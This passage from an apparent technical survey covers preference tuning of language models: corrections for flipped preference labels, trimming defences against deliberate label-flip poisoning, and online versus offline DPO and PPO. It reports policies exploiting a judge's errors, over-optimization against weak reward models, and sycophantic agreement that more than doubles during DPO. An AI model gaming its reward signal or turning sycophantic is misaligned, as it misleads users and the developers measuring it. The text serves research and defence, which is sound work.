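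Other methods define unreliable labels differently. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) lets the flip probability depend on the pair, which suits errors that depend on something measurable. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) focuses on answers that appear only once or twice. If two answers differ by 1 in reward, honest labellers still prefer the worse one 27% of the time, so a single comparison can easily mislead. The method gradually adjusts the labels of such pairs until their gradients fade. It scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, but it also changes the rest of the objective, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the adjusted labels.

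### What one label can reveal

Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would not identify every flipped label. Suppose 20% of labels have been flipped at random, and a label favours B. If 99% of people prefer A, the chance that this label was flipped is 96%. If 80% prefer A, the chance is 50%, because the label is just as likely to be an unflipped one from someone who prefers B. If 60% prefer A, the chance is 27%.

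Luo and colleagues turn this into a general limit. When each of n pairs has only one label, finding every flipped label requires true margins of about ln n. For 64,000 pairs, that margin is 11.1, so 99.998% of people would have to agree on each pair. They conclude that no method can undo flips on close calls. Gao and colleagues found that errors on close calls hurt DPO about as much as random errors.

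Clear-cut mistakes are much easier to find. In simulations with a linear model, Luo and colleagues flipped only labels that at least 97% of people would agree on. RW-DPO flagged 95% of those flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. In the language model runs, where flips were random and the margins were less informative, it flagged about 30% of the flips and 11% to 13% of the other pairs.

PLC-DPO's detection results vary even more. With 20% of pairs flipped at random, its flipped share (the weight it puts on a pair's reversed label) detected flipped pairs with an AUROC of 0.731, where 0.5 is guessing. The share averaged 0.473 on flipped pairs and 0.197 on the rest. Because there were four times as many unflipped pairs, they still received about 62% of the total weight on reversed labels. When Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs instead, the AUROC was 0.493 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.293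 at 5%, which is worse than guessing.

Luo and colleagues applied PLC-DPO's formula to their own final models and found that its correction was spread evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs. Timing may explain why this result differs from 0.731. Cho and colleagues trained for one epoch and accumulated their score during training, so they scored each pair before the policy had fitted its label. After two epochs, the policy may have learned many of the wrong labels, and the formula would then treat them as correct.

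### How much the corrections gain

In Luo and colleagues' experiment, both pair-by-pair methods did far better than the global corrections. The next table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, after two epochs and averaged over three seeds.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
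| Robust DPO | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Repaired labels probably don't explain all of RW-DPO's gain. At a flip rate of 30%, about 26% of the pairs it left at full weight still had flipped labels. RW-DPO still scored 55.1%, while plain DPO trained on 20% to 30% flips scored at most 41.7%. One reason may be that the flagged pairs have the largest gradient weights, so removing them changes training more than removing the same number of other pairs would.

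Another likely reason is that both methods speed up training. On the original labels, their win rate after one epoch was about 49%, against 37.8% for plain DPO. A second epoch cut that lead from 11 points to 3 or 4. Every method used the same learning rate, and a better rate or a third epoch might have helped plain DPO catch up. Faster training wouldn't explain the whole 20-point gap with 30% of labels flipped, but it makes it hard to attribute the gap to noise resistance alone.

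Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 60.5%, and Dr. DPO's averaged 50.3%. PLC-DPO's gain came from two of the four datasets. On the other two, Nectar and the ORPO mix, which they consider comparatively clean, it won only 50.6% and 50.2%. They then flipped some of the preference labels in Nectar and the ORPO mix and compared each method with DPO trained on the same corrupted pairs. They also tested *ROPO* (2024), which gives doubtful pairs less weight or drops them but never reverses them, and *RE-PO*, which mixes the recorded and reversed labels without a tie case.

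| Method | Nectar, original | Nectar, 30% flips | ORPO mix, original | ORPO mix, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 46.2% | 54.3% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.0% | 55.1% | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 68.7% |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 69.5% |

This is better evidence that PLC-DPO helps against noise, because PLC-DPO has an advantage only when labels are flipped. Dr. DPO's small gains may be partly due to a beta of 0.01, which keeps margins small and the pairs' weights nearly equal. With 30% of the labels flipped, ROPO performed nearly as well as PLC-DPO without reversing any labels itself, but it seriously hurt performance on the original Nectar data.

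The size of PLC-DPO's gain also depends on the judge, which was a reward model in most of these comparisons. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate against plain DPO with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged and 77% when the reward model did. The correction also didn't prevent over-optimization. Every method eventually got worse on Anthropic's dialogue data, although PLC-DPO did so considerably later than the others.

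Nearly all of these tests use random flips, which are the easiest kind to correct. In the linear simulations, random flips shrank the scale of the learned preferences and made their direction less accurate, but didn't bias it towards any particular error. Luo and colleagues also tested flips that depended on an irrelevant feature, as a biased judge's errors might. None of the losses did much to correct the resulting bias. Averaged over flip rates of 10% to 40%, the angle between the learned and true preferences was 34 degrees for both plain and robust DPO and 32 for RW-DPO, compared with 9 with clean labels.

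### Trimming against deliberate flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. It proposes removing the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels had been flipped, without trying to detect whether they were.

For a log-linear policy, a developer can measure that damage before training. Each answer is represented by a list of features, and v is the difference between the two answers' lists. The gradient weights for the recorded label and its opposite always sum to 1, so flipping the label shifts the pair's gradient by exactly β × v at every stage of training. The length of that shift is the pair's impact score. A flip doesn't change the score, so an attacker can't use one to hide a pair from this measurement.

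Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest scores. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weights, giving the highest scores the smallest weights. If K is at least the true number of flipped labels, both methods guarantee a limit on how far the policy can end up from one trained on clean data.

The main tests used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with a simple policy built on sentence embeddings in place of a language model. When an attack flipped the 30% of pairs with the highest impact, the KL divergence from the clean policy was 0.155 for plain DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the most favourable case for trimming, because the attack concentrates on the pairs that the defence removes. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, combining trimming with a penalty on parameter changes gave a divergence 9.3% lower than the penalty alone.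 When an attack affected less than 20% of the pairs, the information lost through trimming could do more harm than the attack.

Trimming high-impact pairs removes those whose answers differ most, and clearly different answers are often the most useful for DPO. Trimming could also miss an attack on a narrow subject. For example, it would remove flipped pairs about drug doses only if their answers differed unusually much.

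### Correction or filtering

An outside judge, such as a reward model, can also filter out wrong labels before training. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong and the reward model independently errs on 15% of pairs. Keeping only the pairs where the reward model agrees with the label leaves 74.5% of the data, with about 3% of those labels wrong. Relabelling the disputed pairs to match the reward model would leave 15% of all labels wrong, the same as before. Relabelling therefore makes sense only when the reward model is clearly more accurate than the original labels.

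Real errors aren't independent, because close pairs are hard for every judge and judges share a preference for long answers, so the true improvement will be smaller. An outside judge can still catch errors that the policy has already learned. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model that Cho and colleagues used disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. Scoring a dataset with a reward model of the policy's size takes roughly a quarter of the compute of one DPO epoch.

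Filtering can also work without an outside judge. In the linear simulations, Luo and colleagues dropped the pairs that fitted worst and measured the error in the learned preferences relative to the true size of those preferences.

| Method | No flips | 20% random flips | 40% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic loss | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Conservative | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Robust | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
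| Dropping the worst-fitting pairs | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| RW-DPO | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

At a flip rate of 20%, dropping pairs achieved over 90% of RW-DPO's improvement. On clean labels, dropping pairs and the robust loss both did much worse than no correction, while RW-DPO did only slightly worse. RW-DPO's main advantage here is that it does less damage when the developer overestimates the noise.

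A developer should therefore first have a careful reader check a few hundred labels. If few are wrong, plain DPO is the sensible choice, especially since none of the 19 alternative losses in Li's study significantly beat it. If many are wrong and a trustworthy judge is available, filtering is easier to inspect than a new loss, and the filtered pairs work with any training method.

A correction is worth its extra setting mainly when the noise is substantial, the errors look random, and no better judge is available. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO are then the most promising options. Neither needs extra passes through the model, though PLC-DPO has six settings and RW-DPO has two. Robust DPO is reasonable for a short run if repeated labels give a good estimate of the flip rate, with e set slightly below that estimate. Conservative DPO has the weakest results of these methods. Its finite target would matter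 most in a long run, but a developer can stop that run earlier instead. Before adopting any of these methods, it's worth giving plain DPO the same number of trial runs, because some of the reported gains may come from comparison with a baseline that trained too little.

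## Training on the model's own fresh answers

Filtering and corrected losses can repair a dataset's labels, but the answers stay the same while the policy changes, and the mismatch can become very large. Plain DPO reached a KL divergence of 44.9 in Song and colleagues' smaller model, which means that a typical answer from the trained policy is about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as probable under that policy as under the reference policy. If the policy picks up a new fault during training, such as inventing quotations, the dataset probably has no pair that would correct it, because the models that wrote the answers didn't have that fault.

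If other models wrote the pairs, the mismatch exists before training starts. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* on SafeRLHF, which has about 30,000 pairs labeled for helpfulness and safety. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to only 55.4%. When they first ran SFT on the dataset's safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%. They attribute the improvement to a smaller mismatch, though imitating safe answers would probably have made the model safer anyway.

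### How often to write new answers

A developer can reduce the mismatch by sampling new answers from the policy during training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the possible schedules with a single number, s, which is how many training steps pass before the policy writes new answers. One cycle works as follows:

1. Copy the current policy to the machines that generate text.
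2. Sample several answers to each prompt in the next s batches.
3. Score the answers with a reward model, or check them with a program.
4. Form pairs. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For math, they pair a random correct answer with a random wrong one, and skip the problem if all the answers are correct or all are wrong.
5. Take s training steps with the ordinary DPO loss.

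| Form of DPO | When the policy writes new answers | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never during training | None |
| Iterative | After each round, usually a full pass through the prompts | Another round of generation and labelling each time |
| Semi-online | Every few steps (5 to 100 in these experiments) | Generation throughout training, in large parallel batches |
| Online | At every step | Generation throughout training, from a copy of the policy that must be updated at every step |

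Semi-online DPO generates as many answers per step as online DPO, so it reduces waiting but not the amount of text generated. Every form of DPO that trains on fresh answers also needs a fast source of labels. People can't label pairs inside a training loop, so unless a program can check the answers, the developer needs a reward model or judge, which DPO was meant to avoid.

If that reward model learned from the original pairs, the new answers add no human judgments. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) therefore classify such training as a kind of offline reinforcement learning, even though the answers are on-policy. It's not obvious that this training should beat DPO on the same pairs.

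### The dispute of 2024

Xu and colleagues argue that PPO is better than DPO. They prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, and they give an example of a policy that minimizes the DPO loss but that PPO cannot reach. That example requires an answer with zero probability under the reference policy. A language model gives every answer some probability, so with the right reward model PPO could reach any policy that minimizes the DPO loss. In practice, the two methods differ in which of these policies they find during training. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such answers improbable.

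In the dialogue experiments, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The gap was much larger on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. PPO raised the share of test problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero. The two methods differed in both the loss and the source of the answers. PPO learned from tests run on its own programs, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset.

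By the end, the DPO model was writing meaningless code, and a run that collapsed this way is weak evidence about what DPO can do with good settings. PPO's results also depended heavily on its setup. On APPS, another coding dataset, a basic version of PPO lowered the score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the reward signal, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%.

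*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same preference pairs. DPO trained the policy directly on the pairs, while PPO used them to train its reward model. PPO did better on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its average lead in safety was 2.3 points, nearly all of it from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO to 79.4. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. With DPO alone, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

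Neither comparison separates the effect of the loss from that of fresh answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separates them by using the IPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a preference model, which then labelled new answers from the policy. A separate preference model judged the results on four datasets. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its best result was higher on every dataset. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version but used one set for the online version.

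They also tested several explanations for the gap. Neither poor coverage nor the low quality of the offline answers convincingly explained it, and it persisted in larger models. Offline policies ranked pairs better but wrote worse answers. Using pairs from a model close to the starting policy did help offline training.

Tajwar and colleagues studied when fresh answers help, using both toy problems and language models. On-policy sampling helped most when the reference policy was unlikely to produce the best answers. When good answers were already common, offline training could be enough, even without making bad answers less likely.

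For example, suppose the best answers have about 50 words but the reference policy writes about 200. The first pairs might compare answers of 180 and 220 words, which shows only that shorter is better. Once the policy writes about 150 words, new pairs might compare 130 with 170. Repeating this brings the policy towards 50 words, and the labels then start to favour the longer answer whenever the shorter one leaves too much out. Offline DPO uses only the first set of pairs, which don't show how short an answer should be.

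### Later comparisons

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. They trained the reward model only once and didn't tune it, so PPO could probably have done better. Because testing changes to PPO took so much more machine time, they used DPO for most of their preference tuning and used PPO only for tasks with checkable answers.

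They also found a way to use the model's own answers with less compute. Before DPO started, they sampled answers from the SFT model and paired them with answers from other models. Including these pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers. The pairs made up about 7% of the 271,409 in the final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model. They require no generation during training, but the answers aren't updated as the policy changes.

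Lanchantin and colleagues compared the training schedules, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained separate models for math, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them. The math column gives accuracy on 500 competition problems. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Steps between refreshes | Math | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
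|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

For math, refreshing the answers every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step, and DPO did as well as GRPO. For chat, online DPO beat GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 4 on Arena-Hard, so the results don't show which loss is better. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable for chat, where a full pass through the prompts took only 32 steps.

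The chat comparison probably overstates how much fresh answers generally improve on offline DPO. Training used only 1,000 prompts, so the offline run had about 1,000 distinct pairs, far fewer than a developer would normally use. Over 1,500 steps, each pair would have been repeated about 47 times, although Lanchantin and colleagues limited the damage from repetition by choosing the best checkpoint from each run.

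Fresh answers may also reduce likelihood displacement. In the math runs, the probability of the chosen answers didn't fall much, and adding an SFT term to the loss didn't help. This fits the squeezing account, because answers the policy has just written rarely have very low probability.

Online training runs sometimes diverged suddenly, and raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer, made this less common. In math, keeping the reference policy fixed made it more likely that answers would become very short and performance would drop. In chat, answers kept getting longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher.

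In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing the most informative pairs could lower the cost of labelling for online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their method picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It had no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the policy's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. They tried only one selection method, so a different one might still help.

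### Whether fresh answers prevent the decline

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the win rate from online training also rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Training on fresh answers raised the peak but didn't prevent the decline. Fresh answers fill gaps in the dataset's coverage, but the policy can still learn to exploit the labeler's errors.

Oh and colleagues show that training on fresh answers can badly damage a model when the judge is weak. When a small DeBERTa model labelled the pairs, some policies beat the SFT model in more than 90% of comparisons according to the same judge, while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger reward models gave smaller gains in win rate and generally did less damage to accuracy. Selecting pairs did help in one fragile case, Gemma 2B with the DeBERTa judge. Accuracy there fell by 12.4 points on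 average with random pairs, because some seeds collapsed, but by only 0.4 with selected pairs.

Training can also harm performance on tasks that the judge doesn't score. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with online DPO on chat prompts alone, math accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained on chat and math prompts together, math accuracy was 57.3% and the Arena-Hard score rose from 50.4 to 57.1.

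Iterative DPO adds a further risk if each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. For a fixed reward r, the ideal policies after one and two rounds are:

π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) × exp(r(y)/β) = π₀(y) × exp(2r(y)/β)

The ideal policy after k rounds is therefore the same as after one round with beta divided by k. Suppose two answers are equally good and start at 50% each, but the judge overrates one by 0.2. With beta at 0.1, that answer's ideal probability is 88% after one round, 98% after two and 99.97% after four. With the original reference policy, it would stay at 88% after any number of rounds. These figures assume that the judge's labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If the judge always gives the same verdict, the probability approaches 100% even with a fixed reference.

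Xu and colleagues updated the reference in this way for four rounds on SafeRLHF, using a reward model to label the new answers. The share of safe answers was 86.7% after the first round, 99.7% after the second, and 99.9% after both the third and fourth. Helpfulness, as scored by evaluation models not used in training, did not decline, but it stayed low, at −2.96 after the fourth round compared with 4.47 for PPO from the same SFT model. Four rounds on one dataset are too few to rule out a later decline.

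Training on fresh answers therefore delays the decline and raises the best result, but the developer still has to stop training before the decline begins. To decide when to stop, the developer has to use a different judge from the one that labels the pairs.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 models are trained with SFT, then offline DPO, then reinforcement learning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order for the previous generation, whose 32-billion-parameter model used GRPO in the last stage. According to *Olmo 3*, most recent work on open reasoning models had skipped preference tuning, which people saw mainly as a way to align models with human values and preferences. SmolLM3 was an exception. The Olmo 3 developers kept DPO because it still improved their reasoning model after further SFT had begun to make the model worse.

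They tested whether reinforcement learning makes the DPO stage unnecessary. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.1 after SFT. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and both together to 74.1. DPO therefore added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it. Each score comes from a single evaluation, and reinforcement learning ran for only 1,000 steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the 2.2-point gap.

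One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs the policy to find some correct answers by itself. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts have a 15% chance of including a correct answer. At 10%, the chance is 57%. After DPO, the Olmo model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, which gives later training more correct answers to learn from.

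The model that answers without long reasoning shows what each stage contributes. These are scores for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
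| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

DPO produced all of the gain in chat, and reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the gain in coding and following precise instructions. Both helped with math.

The DPO checkpoint with the highest benchmark score was not the best starting point for reinforcement learning, the final stage. Limiting length differences within pairs improved results only after that stage. The developers suspect this is because answers were limited to 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, so a more concise model could fit in more useful reasoning. Training that started from the higher-scoring model, which gave longer answers, also showed signs of instability earlier.

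Faults from the DPO stage can also survive later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with users. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. DPO on only the pairs picked by a GPT judge produced less sycophantic agreement than DPO on only the pairs from two Qwen models. Developers should therefore test for such faults right after DPO, while retraining still takes fairly little compute.

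### Where a program can check the answers

The benefit of reinforcement learning over DPO is clearest on tasks such as math and coding, where a program can replace the reward model. With GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

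Online DPO matched GRPO on math, so DPO's loss isn't necessarily the obstacle on such tasks. However, Xu and colleagues found that iterative DPO lowered their 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 34.2%, even though test cases labelled the programs. When none of the five sampled programs worked, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which brings back the mismatch. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, which may explain part of the difference.

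The benefit of this extra stage varies. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised the GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the extra stage raised the MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3%.

Generating answers takes even more compute when the model reasons at length. The Olmo 3 reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average during reinforcement learning. In a typical run, updating the model took only 125 of the roughly 1,000 seconds in each step. The 32-billion-parameter run used about five times as much compute to generate answers as to train on them.

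Checkable rewards can also lead to over-optimization. Lambert and colleagues found that runs with a weaker KL penalty moved further from the starting model and usually had lower average scores. The Olmo 3 developers dropped the penalty and report no such problem, but they trained on several kinds of task at once. When they trained only on precise instructions, IFEval scores rose while AlpacaEval scores fell. Mixing in math, code and general chat avoided this trade-off, but a language model had to judge the responses to the chat prompts.
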